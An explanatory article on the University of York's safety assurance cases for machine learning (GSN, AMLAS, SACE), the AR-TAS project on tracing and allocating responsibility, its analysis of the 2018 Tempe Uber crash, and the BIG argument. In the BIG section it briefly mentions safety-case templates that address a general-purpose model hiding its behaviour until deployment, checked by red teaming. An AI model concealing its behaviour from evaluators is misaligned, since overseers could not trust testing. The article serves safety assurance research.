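# AR-TAS and York's safety assurance cases for machine learning and AI

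## From the 1990s to 2022: York's safety case methods and the start of AR-TAS

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. Engineers write safety cases for reactors, railways, aircraft and medical devices, often because a regulator requires one before the system may operate. The broader term "assurance case" covers arguments of this kind about any property, such as security. Researchers at the University of York have worked on how to write these arguments since the 1990s and have extended the method to machine learning and to autonomous systems, which act without direct human control. In November 2021 the university announced a project called Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (AR-TAS). Its aim was to bring the same discipline to arguments about who is responsible for what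 an autonomous system does.

Safety cases took hold in Britain in industries where one accident can kill many people. Since 1965, a licensing law has required nuclear operators to justify the safety of their sites. Offshore oil followed after July 1988, when explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that every operator submit a safety case for its installation, and regulations of 1992 made this compulsory. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that a plant has the prescribed valves, but checklists lag behind new designs, and nobody has to explain why the plant as a whole is safe. A safety case requires that explanation from the company that runs the plant and knows it best. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, apply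 the same reasoning to machine learning. The field has no settled safety practice to comply with, so developers have to explain why what they did was enough.

### Goal Structuring Notation

A safety case written in prose can run to hundreds of pages, which makes a missing step in the argument easy to overlook. In the early 1990s, York researchers devised Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which shows each step of the argument in a diagram. Its users now maintain it as a public standard, and the Assurance Case Working Group published the third version, *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard*, in 2021. In a GSN diagram, a rectangle holds a "goal", or claim. A parallelogram holds a "strategy", which explains how the claims below it support the claim above. A circle holds a "solution", which refers to evidence such as a test report. Other shapes record context, assumptions and justifications.

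The standard's teaching example is a fictional factory press. The top goal is that the press is acceptably safe to operate within a named plant, and context boxes point to documents on the press design, its operation and the plant. The argument supports this goal with two strategies, addressing every identified operating hazard and showing compliance with every applicable regulation. The hazard strategy has three sub-goals, one per hazard. One is that the press sufficiently mitigates the danger of operators trapping their hands in the drive machinery. Two narrower claims support this sub-goal: a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and belts, and the press halts safely if someone tampers with the cage. The cage claim is supported by a further claim that the design provides adequate protection, with an inspection report as evidence. The tampering claim has no support yet, only a note that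 it needs more explanation.

Readers can see that gap in the diagram, and making such gaps visible is the main reason for drawing one. But GSN does not test whether an argument is good, and the Assurance Case Working Group warns that using the notation does not establish the truth of what it documents.

Many safety cases have a similar structure, and in 1997 Tim Kelly and John McDermid of York published a way to reuse it through argument patterns. A pattern is a GSN diagram with blanks, in curly brackets, for the details of a particular system. Each of York's two main methods for autonomous systems combines a set of patterns with a process for producing the evidence that fills them.

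### AMLAS: arguing that a learned component is safe

Engineers can check conventional software against a detailed specification. A machine-learning component mostly lacks one, because developers supply examples and a training algorithm finds a function that fits them. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP), a research programme at the University of York, responded with Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), released on 4 February 2021 and announced in the university's *AAIP launches new guidance to assure the safety of machine learned components* (2021). Developers finish each of AMLAS's six stages by filling in an argument pattern. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for the learned part of a pedestrian emergency-braking system, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence across these stages.

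The first stage, scoping, sets out the claim that the component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it, in a defined environment. The system's hazard analysis and descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component support this claim. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, use the example of a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing. They don't state the vehicle-level hazard, but it is plainly that the car hits someone on the crossing. The component's requirement is that when the car is 50 metres away, the object detector must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing, in their correct position. The requirement deliberately doesn't mention a neural network, because it has to hold whatever technology the developers choose later.

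In the second stage the developers turn this into requirements that a model can pass or fail. A detector of this type draws a box around each person in the image. The requirement becomes that no box may be more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian. Hawkins and colleagues then refine it further:

- The detector must place the specified feature within 5 pixels of its actual position in each frame.
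- It must identify the presence of any person in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93.
- It must keep performing across the range of lighting the vehicle will meet, and whatever a person's pose.

The claims at this stage are that the new requirements preserve the intent of the old one and that the model meets them. Expert review or simulation supports the first claim, and evidence for the second comes later, from verification.

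Unlike "correct position", these numbers can be checked. But Hawkins and colleagues take them from a 2020 paper led by Lydia Gauerhof and do not derive them, and this translation into numbers is probably the weakest part of the whole argument. Five pixels represents a much larger distance on the road for a pedestrian far from the camera than for one nearby. An accuracy of 0.93 also counts all mistakes equally, although the guidance itself points out that reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than reading it as 30. Developers have to justify the translation in writing, and a reviewer has to decide whether to believe their justification.

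Data comes third, because the examples largely specify what the model should do. The claim is that three separate sets of data are sufficient: one for building the model, one for the developers' own tests, and a verification set that the developers must not see. The team writes requirements for the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, then produces validation results to show that each set meets them. For the pedestrian detector, relevance includes using camera positions that match those on the real vehicle. Accuracy requires a labelling rule, such as defining a pedestrian's position as the point of the body closest to the roadway.

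Completeness is harder to achieve. For a road-sign classifier, Hawkins and colleagues multiply 43 types of sign by seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction to get 16,856 combinations. They accept that most practical datasets will have gaps, and they ask developers to find them and argue that they do not undermine the system's safety. A dataset can also lack balance without anyone noticing. Their example is a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, which was trained on data from a group of patients that was 93.6% male.

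The fourth stage, learning, adds the claim that the developers built the model appropriately. Their evidence is the internal test results and a log of why they chose this type of model, how they tuned it and what process they followed. If no candidate model passes, they go back to the data or the requirements.

Verification then has to show that the model meets each safety requirement on inputs that played no part in development. People sufficiently independent of the developers look for realistic ways to make the model fail, using tests, mathematical proof or both. A proof can establish a property that has little bearing on real conditions. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a guarantee that the model's answer for one image stays the same when pixels change by less than 0.06, but a user can learn very little from this about how the model performs in rain.

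The sixth stage is deployment, where the claim is that the component still meets its allocated requirements inside the real system and continues to meet them in use. The evidence is a set of integration tests on defined scenarios, plus a log of the errors the team expects and how the system copes with them. A pedestrian detector reappears as an example with a different target, 80% accuracy, which it cannot reach on every frame. The system therefore uses the majority result over several consecutive frames. If each of five frames were right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be right about 94% of the time. The real gain is smaller because consecutive frames are far from independent (a pedestrian in deep shade in one frame is in deep shade in the next), and testing is needed to measure it.

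AMLAS mainly covers models trained on labelled examples before deployment. In 2025, Paterson and colleagues kept its six stages unchanged and described applications in healthcare, automotive and aerospace. They said they were concerned with traditional machine learning, such as image classifiers, rather than large language models.

### SACE: arguing that the whole system is safe

The AMLAS argument explicitly assumes that the allocated requirements are right. If 50 metres is too short a distance for the car to stop, even a perfect AMLAS case will not reveal it. Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE), which York first issued in July 2022, deals with the upper part of the argument, which concerns whether those requirements are right. The Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity that funds York's work in this area, describes SACE as sitting above AMLAS.

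*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) starts from the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. It divides this claim into safety inside the operating context the designers planned for and safety outside it, and provides eight argument patterns. Several of these patterns support the safety claim indirectly, by arguing that the case has sound foundations, for example that the list of hazards omits nothing important.

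The first is the operating context pattern. Designers write an "operational domain model", a description of the conditions in which the system can safely act on its own, and argue that it is complete and correct. For a robot that delivers packages around an office, a model that lists only "walls" and "doors" is too coarse. Some sensors cannot detect translucent ones, so the model must also specify the material.

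For the hazardous scenarios pattern, analysts go through each decision the robot makes. For each combination of what is really in its path and what its software detects there, they work out the result of every available option. If the robot has not detected an object in its path, continuing at the same speed means a collision. Caution can also be dangerous, since a driverless car that stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who does not exist may be hit from behind. The pattern's claim is that the analysts have found all such scenarios.

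The third pattern concerns the "safe operating concept", a set of requirements on the whole system's behaviour, along with any restrictions that apply when something breaks. For instance, a passenger shuttle that loses its long-range sensors might continue at low speed to a safe place. The designers argue that the system sufficiently mitigates every hazardous scenario if it keeps to the concept.

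The next three patterns repeat at each level of the design, from the whole vehicle down to subsystems and components. The safety requirements pattern is for arguing that each level preserves the intent of the level above. The design pattern covers the engineers' choices, including backup components, which help only if they do not all fail in the same way. The hazardous failures pattern covers dangers that the design introduces. For example, an object detector in the office robot might turn out to miss translucent walls, and the engineers might add a different type of sensor. For a component that uses machine learning, the engineers can switch to AMLAS.

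The seventh pattern is for operation outside the defined context. Designers must show that the system recognises when it is leaving that context, makes the transition safely, and then follows a strategy to minimise risk. Boundaries are often vague. For example, a farm robot cleared for rain but not for snow has to cope with sleet. Handing over to a human is an obvious but weak strategy. Hawkins and colleagues report that drivers can take around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking control, and at 70 mph the car covers more than a kilometre in that time. One of the AMLAS examples is a car that hands control back to its driver when daylight fades, and assessing the component alone would not show whether that is safe.

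Verification is the eighth pattern. At each level of the design, the team shows by testing, formal proof or both that the system satisfies every safety requirement. The team must also explain why its tests cover enough of the operating conditions, scenarios and rare events.

In version 1.1, dated 27 July 2026, York revised this last pattern, gave new names and descriptions to the documents that the verification stage produces, and made a few minor changes elsewhere. The main addition is a separate verification plan, in which the team sets out and justifies specific tests, environments and tools. A log then records who did what and when. The overall strategy must now also explain how the activities together provide adequate verification. The other seven patterns are essentially unchanged since 2022.

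SACE does not define "sufficiently safe". Hawkins and colleagues treat the definition as an input for others to settle on legal and ethical grounds, and they show why settling it is difficult. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, asked the public whether a self-driving car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no at-fault accidents, or safer than the average driver. No option won a majority. Hawkins and colleagues also observe that the occupants of an autonomous car and other road users bear its risks, while the engineers who build it judge whether those risks are acceptable. In SACE, this is a reason to write down the basis for accepting a risk. AR-TAS took a very similar question as its whole subject.

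### AR-TAS: from safety to responsibility

On 24 November 2021, the University of York's *Assuring Responsibility for Trusted Autonomous Systems* announced a £700,000 award from UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, through its Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme. The university's *Researchers to develop framework to determine legal and moral responsibilities* said the project would run for 30 months but gave no start or end date. Thirty months from the announcement would be May 2024.

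Ibrahim Habli, a York computer scientist and co-author of AMLAS and SACE, led the project. The other investigators were John McDermid and Zoe Porter in computer science, Paul Noordhof and Annette Zimmermann in philosophy, and Phillip Morgan in law. Porter's doctorate was in philosophy, Noordhof had written a book on causation, and Morgan specialised in tort, the law of civil wrongs. The University of York's *Project team* also lists partners who were to help run real-world case studies, including a Bradford hospital trust, the self-driving company Wayve and the vehicle engineering firm Horiba Mira.

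AMLAS and SACE came from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, a partnership between York and Lloyd's Register Foundation that was separate from this grant and has since become the Centre for Assuring Autonomy. The Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* lists a duration of 2017 to 2028 and a grant of £13.9 million, about twenty times the AR-TAS award. The programme's staff overlapped heavily with AR-TAS's. McDermid directed the programme, Habli co-led its research, and Porter was a research associate on it.

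AR-TAS set out to trace and allocate responsibility for autonomous systems. The University of York's *About the Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (AR-TAS) project* defines "tracing" responsibility as following a system's decision or outcome back, as far as possible, to the decisions of designers, engineers, operators or users, and understanding what led to it. "Allocating" responsibility means giving different people role responsibilities, the tasks and duties that come with a position, across the system's life. It also means working out in advance who would be legally liable and morally responsible for the system's decisions and outcomes.

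If the car in the AMLAS example hit someone at a crossing, tracing might lead from the missed detection back to a team that accepted a dataset with too few types of crossing. Allocation would have established beforehand who had a duty to check that dataset and who would answer for the injury. The existing methods provide some of the information needed, since developers record the reasons for their choices in an AMLAS development log, and a SACE verification log records who carried out each activity. Neither log establishes who must answer for the result, and there may be outcomes for which nobody clearly must. Philosophers and lawyers call these responsibility gaps.

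The planned work had three levels. Philosophers and lawyers would first clarify the kinds of responsibility involved. The team would then adapt techniques from the assurance of high-risk systems, and finally produce a method that developers, regulators and others could use in design, operation and accident investigations. The University of York's *Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (AR-TAS)* describes the planned primary output as a "responsibility assurance case", which would give reasons and evidence for believing that a system's developers and operators had sufficiently and completely traced and allocated responsibility for it.

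Completeness is hard to promise. Hawkins and colleagues concede in SACE that nobody can list every scenario on an open city street, and York's own definition of tracing requires it only as far as possible. The project's planners also acknowledged that the complexity of the technology, the organisations and the surroundings makes individual causal contributions hard to tell apart. They concluded from this that assurance matters more as systems grow more complex and autonomous, though the same complexity makes a claim of completeness harder to support.

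## 2022 to 2025: How responsibility enters a safety case

When an autonomous system injures someone, there may be a responsibility gap, in which nobody is clearly responsible, or one person may be held responsible for far too much. AR-TAS researchers treated these problems as connected, because when the people at the end of the chain take the blame, those further back can escape it.

In *What's my role?* (2024), Ryan, Porter and colleagues attribute responsibility gaps to two difficulties with machine learning. Engineers cannot fully see how a learned component reaches its outputs, so they struggle to ensure that it behaves safely. They also struggle to define in advance the conditions the component will meet.

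Blame for a failure tends to fall on whoever was nearest. Tom Lawton of Bradford's hospital trust and colleagues at York call this person a "liability sink", an operator who absorbs blame for outputs they did not create and may not have understood well enough to correct. A doctor using a decision-support tool risks blame whether they follow its advice or ignore it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, uses the related term "moral crumple zone" and finds the pattern in explanations of Chernobyl, where the plant's operators took much of the blame.

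Another difficulty is the problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson described in 1980. So many people contribute to what a large organisation does that it is hard, even in principle, to determine who is responsible for the result. Machine learning adds more contributors, including the people who collected the data and the suppliers of software tools.

Engineering projects already record who does what, often in a RACI matrix, a chart that marks people as responsible, accountable, consulted or informed for each task. In the November 2025 white paper *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues argue that these charts are too coarse. The charts assign broad tasks, such as preparing the safety case, and are poorly suited to the long supply chain behind a learned component or to questions of legal liability. A chart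 can list someone as responsible for the data even though nobody has decided whether that means cleaning it, explaining its faults or paying for the damage.

### Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O

The AR-TAS team's remedy starts with the formula "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", which appeared in a 2023 preprint, *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, and in a journal article by Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025). The AR-TAS grant funded this framework. The papers on modelling also credit York's partnership with Lloyd's Register Foundation, so they belong to both programmes.

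The actor can be an AI-based system, an individual human or an institution. There are seven kinds of occurrence. Three are the decisions, actions and omissions of people and institutions, and three more are the decisions, actions and omissions of AI systems, which carry an asterisk so that nobody confuses a car's decision* to brake with a manager's decision to sell the car. The last kind is a consequence, such as a collision or a death. "Responsible" has four senses, which Porter and colleagues adapt from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart:

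| Sense | Meaning | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | A is a cause of O | A passes the NESS test, explained below |
| Role | A's position brings tasks, moral duties or legal duties | Four criteria of fairness, explained below |
| Legal liability | The law can punish A or make A pay | For negligence: A owed a duty of care and breached it, the breach caused the harm, and the harm fell within the duty's scope |
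| Moral | A is the author of O ("attributability"), or deserves blame for it ("accountability") | For authorship: A was a cause, could have chosen otherwise and could have foreseen the result. For blame: A also fell short of a moral duty or standard of care |

Porter and colleagues accept that an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but they rule out other kinds of responsibility. No legal system treats it as a person, and they argue that it is not a moral agent because it cannot choose to act differently. A company that speaks of transferring responsibility to its software is therefore either mistaken or making an excuse. Institutions count as moral agents only in a weak sense that reduces to the agency of their members, which matters when nobody can identify the members who made the decision.

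Under the NESS (Necessary Element of a Sufficient Set) test, an actor's conduct is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that were together enough to produce the outcome, and the set would not have been enough without it. Suppose two fires reach a house at once, each large enough to destroy it. The house would still have burned if either fire had been absent, so neither would count as a cause if we asked only whether the outcome would have happened anyway. Both are causes under the NESS test, because each is necessary to a set that leaves out the other. A careless software team and a careless driver can also both be causes, but the test does not rank them, so deciding who contributed more takes further argument.

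Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary but not sufficient for legal liability. The claim that it is necessary is slightly too strong. Ryan and colleagues noted in 2024 that an actor can be vicariously responsible without having contributed causally. The usual example is an employer who pays for an employee's negligence.

Role responsibility differs in that somebody assigns it, so the useful question is whether the assignment is fair. Porter and colleagues propose that the role should be clearly stated, suit its context, be achievable with the person's abilities and support, and not conflict with their other duties. Expecting a driver to take instant control of an automated car is unfair because it isn't achievable. Telling an engineer to deliver on time is unfair if the deadline leaves no time to make the product safe, because the two duties then conflict.

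### From a diagram to evidence

Ryan and colleagues turned the formula into diagrams. They adapted an existing notation for human tasks in operations such as managing a fire, and extended it to the people who develop and regulate a system. Each type of actor has its own symbol, and a rectangle represents an occurrence. A document symbol marks a "resource", such as a dataset or a warning, which one actor produces and another uses. Resources matter because they may be the only connection between the clinic staff who typed in patient records and the doctor who relies on a prediction years later. Arrows show who is responsible for what and in which sense, who uses what, and who is subordinate to whom.

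A team of specialists, including lawyers, starts with an initial model of who is supposed to do what. They list the actors involved in operating the system and work back to those who developed it. Then they go through the tasks with guidewords, prompts that engineers have long used to imagine failures in industrial plants. Ryan and colleagues wrote seven for responsibilities:

- **Insufficient or partial:** someone performs the task but does not fully meet its requirements.
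- **Misassigned:** the task belongs with a different actor.
- **Overloaded:** an actor has too many tasks, or tasks that are too burdensome.
- **Duplicated or conflicting:** two or more actors do the same or similar things and may get in each other's way.
- **Missing:** nobody does it.
- **Early, late or out of order:** the timing causes a problem.
- **Incorrect:** something else is wrong with how the actor does it.

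For each failure, the team works out the effect on safety and adds, changes or reassigns tasks. It also draws an analysed model, in which the arrows change type. For example, a car should warn its driver of a pedestrian, and the driver should respond. If the warning comes late and the driver reacts too late, the car's system becomes only a cause of the collision, while the driver may be morally or legally responsible for it.

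In the white paper, Ryan and colleagues place these models in a safety case beside fault trees and hazard logs, the documents in which engineers record how a system might fail and what they did about it. In GSN terms, a model would be a "solution". The goal it supports might be, for example, that the developers have identified and managed the risks that arise from how responsibilities are divided. A regulator or independent assessor would then judge whether the evidence supports that claim. A model is decent evidence that somebody looked for badly divided duties, but much weaker evidence that the people named on it have the time and skill to carry out their duties.

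### The Tempe collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Ryan and colleagues used these findings in both of their papers.

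Their initial model sets out the duties before the crash. The federal road safety regulator oversaw the testing of automated vehicles, but developers could choose whether to submit a safety assessment. Uber had a moral duty to maintain a culture in which staff could raise concerns. It also had to analyse the risks of its experimental cars, develop the driving system, train the safety driver and check that she stayed attentive. The driving system's task was to warn of a collision. The driver had to watch the road and take over in an emergency, and other road users had to look out for collisions too. The analysed model then adds what went wrong:

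| Actor | Duty or task | Shortfall | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving system | Warn of a collision | Late: it kept reclassifying the pedestrian, and each change erased the record of her path | None possible |
| Safety driver | Watch the road and intervene | Insufficient and late: she was distracted | Guilty plea to endangerment |
| Uber | Analyse risks | Insufficient: the analysis did not give the driving system adequate safety requirements | Prosecutors found no criminal liability; Uber settled the civil claim |
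| Uber | Monitor the driver | Insufficient: it underestimated how far people stop paying attention to automation they trust | As above |
| Uber | Maintain a safety culture | Insufficient: staff felt discouraged from raising concerns | As above |
| Regulators and lawmakers | Oversee testing | Insufficient | None |
| Pedestrian | Follow the rules of the road | She crossed illegally at night, possibly impaired by drugs | None |

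The arrows link the shortfalls in a chain, in which a weak risk analysis led to weak requirements, which led to a late warning, which left the driver less time. BTW Media reports that Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking in autonomous mode, and relied on the driver as its main safeguard in emergencies beyond the system's braking limits. Each earlier failure made her job harder. She was still negligent, which neither York paper disputes. But the NTSB named her failure to monitor as the probable cause and Uber's failings as contributing factors, and only she was held criminally liable.

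Investigators had already found nearly all of these shortfalls, so the model mainly contributes the links rather than the facts. It also has gaps. Neither paper discusses Uber's decision, about five months before the crash, to merge two operators' jobs into one, which is a clear case for the "overloaded" guideword. The model also treats Uber as a single institution, without identifying anyone inside it, because the public reports do not name individuals. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge this as an instance of the problem of many hands, which the diagram can show but cannot resolve without the company's internal records.

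The regulator's part shows how investigating past events can lead to a new allocation of responsibility. Ensar Becic, an NTSB project manager, told a panel that investigators kept asking how to judge a developer's safety measures when there were "no standards and assessment protocols", according to FreightWaves. The board recommended making safety self-assessments mandatory and having federal regulators evaluate them. In the framework's terms, this would have made a voluntary task a legal duty for developers and given the regulator a task that nobody had.

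### A clinical tool with biased data

Tempe is an easy test because it is judged in hindsight. The other example looks ahead, at a tool that York researchers were developing for doctors who treat type 2 diabetes. The tool predicts whether a patient has a high or low risk of a complication, such as a heart attack, within six months. The training records included about 20 patients from less deprived backgrounds for each one from a more deprived background. Around 15% of the values were missing for the more deprived patients, compared with 5% for the others, so the tool may well be less accurate for the more deprived patients.

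The model helps explain how this happened. Clinic staff kept those records to treat patients, and nobody had the task of collecting data to train an AI. One skipped blood test has almost no effect on the dataset, so blaming any one clinician would be unreasonable. In the white paper, Ryan and colleagues add a task, "compensation for bias", and assign it to the AI developer, who can estimate the missing values and must disclose the residual risk. This is better than leaving the problem with nobody, but estimating missing values does not by itself correct the 20-to-1 imbalance.

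In 2024, Ryan and colleagues analysed the same tool's possible failures, such as a wrong prediction or an explanation too vague to use. They repeatedly proposed that the doctor should talk to the patient and rely on clinical expertise. This remedy helped to deepen a liability sink, which the method was meant to identify. Ryan and colleagues concede that it could overload doctors, lengthen consultations and increase the doctor's burden of risk.

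Both examples are the authors' own illustrations, not trials with safety assessors. By late 2025, Ryan and colleagues had reported positive initial feedback from experts and said that a formal study with industrial practitioners or a trial on a real safety case would be valuable. Nobody has yet shown that two teams would draw the same model of one system, or that having a model would help an assessor reach a better decision.

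### From accountability to answerability

The two Tempe analyses differ in how they treat moral responsibility. In 2024, Ryan and colleagues used the distinction between authorship and blame, and judged the driver blameworthy. They held Uber morally responsible for its poor safety culture but only causally responsible for the insufficient risk analysis, because staff had worked under heavy pressure, amid fears for the organisation's survival, and so perhaps had not acted voluntarily. Oddly, this reasoning lets the company's bad working conditions reduce its own responsibility.

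The white paper replaces both categories with "answerability". An actor is answerable for something if it is appropriate to ask them to justify it, and whether they deserve blame depends on the reasons they give. Under this concept, Uber is answerable for the risk analysis, and the pressure on its staff is part of the justification to be assessed. Ryan and colleagues explain that their experience of safety engineering and discussions with practitioners convinced them that the older categories could be "overly condemnatory and restrictive". Some risk remains in any system, so a team that reduced it as far as possible may be able to justify its decisions even after a death.

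A sister project in the same funding programme had already built on this idea. In a May 2023 podcast, Riley's *AI & Taking Responsibility*, the project's leader, the philosopher Shannon Vallor, argued that responsibility gaps are much older than AI. She said that people often act without full knowledge or control, and that they become more responsible over time by making themselves answerable to one another.

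Answerability seems the better concept for engineers, but it distinguishes less between actors. Both Uber and the driver are answerable for the Tempe crash, and the model doesn't show whose answer is worse. Ryan and colleagues leave to future work the criteria for separating answerable actors from mere causes. Porter and colleagues kept accountability, with its conditions, in the journal article published the same year, so York now has two schemes.

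### Should anyone close the gap?

Lauritz Munch and two co-authors argued in 2023 that a responsibility gap can be welcome. As Ryan and colleagues summarise the argument, a gap spares individuals unfair blame, and handing a decision to a machine can relieve people of the burden of making it. Ryan and colleagues reply that they want to clarify gaps, and reduce them where possible, to protect people from unfair blame and to learn from mistakes, not to punish anyone.

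The liability sink makes their reply stronger than they state it. When no one on the developer's side is held responsible, the blame often falls on someone else, as it did on the driver in Tempe. But this applies only when there is someone nearby to blame. If a system ran with no operator and a fund compensated every victim, much of Munch's argument against blame would still hold. The case for learning from mistakes would also remain, but learning requires knowing what happened and why, which is not quite the same as knowing who must answer for it.

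A harder problem is that engineers and courts have to use the same document. When the project began, Habli told the University of York that it was "about trust and transparency not blame". The papers endorse a "just culture", in which staff report mistakes and safety concerns without fear. They also explain how lawyers would use a safety case after an accident to establish who had which duties and where risk controls failed. Someone who assessed risks diligently and followed good practice could cite the safety case in their defence, at least where liability depends on fault. Good practice for machine learning is still unsettled, so a written record of care could matter a great deal.

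These purposes fit together unless the team finds a problem and leaves it unfixed. An engineer who writes "insufficient" beside the company's own risk analysis has created evidence that the company could foresee the harm. Porter and colleagues describe a fictional crewless ship that hits another vessel after salt clouds its cameras and its software fails to classify the obstacle. They expect that a claimant might pursue whoever made or maintained the cameras, because tracing the software's failure to a person is much harder. A candid responsibility model would make that tracing easier, so a cautious company lawyer might prefer a less candid one. Ryan and colleagues suggest that companies may settle claims partly to escape the "forensic eye" of litigation.

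Because of this worry, NHS England advises its incident investigators not to use the word "cause", which people associate with blame and liability. Porter and colleagues reply that causation is only one of several conditions for liability. This is correct, but a nurse deciding whether to report an error will care more about what happens to colleagues who report. A safety case can probably serve both purposes only if the organisation or the law protects people who contribute candidly to it, and the York papers do not propose a way to do this.

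### The responsibility assurance case

These models are not yet the responsibility assurance case that the University of York had promised. In May 2023, Habli told Riley that the team was building "Assurance Cases for Responsibility", reasoning that neither safety nor an allocation of responsibility can be proved, so both need argument and evidence. In 2024, Ryan and colleagues still listed a safety case framework for their models as future work, and their white paper does not supply one. York had already produced an argument of this type, *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022), but it leaves responsibility to a separate argument. York does not appear to have published an equivalent GSN pattern for responsibility.

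The York papers therefore provide evidence but not the argument it should support. They contain no top-level claim about responsibility, no standard for when an allocation is sufficient and no strategy for showing that it is complete. Ryan and colleagues say it is infeasible to document and link every decision that could affect safety, and they model only the key relationships. That is sensible, but it rules out strict completeness. A more defensible claim would be that the developers used a stated method to search for missing and conflicting duties, and disclosed the gaps they could not close.

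AR-TAS planned a separate assurance case about responsibility, but the later white paper treats badly divided responsibility as another source of risk within a safety case. This gives engineers a practical reason to examine how responsibility is divided. However, some of the questions AR-TAS set out to settle, such as who should compensate a victim when everyone did their job, have no obvious place in an argument that a system is safe.

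## 2025: One argument from ethics down to the AI model

An argument about more than safety might address such questions, and York had already published one in March 2025. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how arguments about ethics, whole systems and individual AI models can fit together in a single case. The work came from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy rather than AR-TAS, although Habli and McDermid worked on both.

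Earlier research on AI safety cases had mostly addressed parts of the problem. One team might study how reliably a neural network detects pedestrians, while another might study who is liable when a doctor relies on a faulty tool. Neither study would show a developer what the complete case should look like. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded", the three requirements for such a case.

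In a balanced argument, avoiding harm is one ethical principle among several. A company might make a driverless car safer by recording everyone near it, but those people would lose some privacy. Developers have to discuss trade-offs like this with the people affected or their representatives, and they may not unjustifiably sacrifice fairness or human autonomy for safety.

Habli and colleagues explain "integrated" using the example of an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. One danger is that the system recommends a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. During training, engineers can penalise the model for doing this. The clinical claim that the risk is under control then depends partly on a technical claim about the penalty, so the assurance case must link the two claims.

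A grounded argument connects measurements of AI to ordinary safety engineering. Developers have to show which hazard makes a model's accuracy or the completeness of its training data relevant to the safety case, and which requirement controls that hazard.

### The four modules

BIG has four modules, each an argument in its own right. The ethics module is at the top and uses York's 2022 pattern, Principles-based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE). The system module is below it and uses SACE. It covers either a physical system, such as a vehicle, or a procedure, such as drug discovery. The other two modules cover the AI models inside the system. One uses AMLAS and is for models trained for a specific purpose. The other is for general-purpose models, such as large language models, which developers build without a particular final system in mind.

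York had no pattern of its own for general-purpose models, so Habli and colleagues point to preliminary templates from other researchers. Many of these address a single danger, such as a model that hides its behaviour until deployment. The evidence would come from capability tests, independent audits and "red teaming", in which people try to make a model misbehave. Habli and colleagues hold that a general-purpose model cannot cause harm on its own, only through a wider system and the people who use it, so they place the module for such models within a larger safety case.

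If a system contains several models, each has its own model argument. Each model usually needs only one of the two types of argument, and a system without a general-purpose model does not need the fourth module. The choice is less clear when a company adapts a general-purpose model to one job. The adapted model has a specific purpose, so the company can set requirements and test the model against them, as in AMLAS. But the model's behaviour also depends on earlier training that the company did not control, which is a good reason to include both arguments.

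### PRAISE: who benefits and who bears the risk

The top claim in PRAISE is that using the system will be ethically acceptable for its intended purpose and context. Porter and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, define this to mean that the people affected could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. The decision can meet this test even if some people object, provided their objections would not remain if they were looking for an arrangement that others with the same aim could also accept.

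Four principles from medical ethics support this claim: the system should benefit people, avoid unjustified harm, respect human autonomy and distribute its effects justly. For each of the first three, developers fill in a matrix, a table that records what happens to each group. They record the kind, likelihood and importance of each benefit and plan how to monitor it. They also need evidence that the benefits are real or at least realistic. For each harm, they record the kind, likelihood and severity, then the residual risk after managing the hazard. Harms include injury, anxiety, invasions of privacy, discrimination and lost work.

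The autonomy matrix covers only people in direct contact with the system and, sometimes, the workers who produce it. Developers check that the system does not deceive people or unduly push them into certain behaviour, that it responds to what people consider important, and that people can give informed consent and physically intervene. A regulator may consent on people's behalf where individual consent is impractical.

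Porter and colleagues illustrate the pattern with a hypothetical robo-taxi service that carries passengers from a city's main railway station to places within a five-mile-wide area. They do not fill in the matrices, but their examples suggest entries such as these:

| Group | Benefits | Residual risks | Constraints on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Convenience, perhaps lower fares | Injury, anxiety, loss of privacy | A lone passenger at night may have to share with a drunken group |
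| Pedestrians and residents | Safer streets, cleaner air | Injury, biased detection, cameras recording them | The service may change their daily behaviour; they may be unable to stop a faulty car |
| Human taxi drivers | None listed | Loss of work | None specified |
| Developer and operator | Income | Financial, legal and reputational losses | Not assessed |

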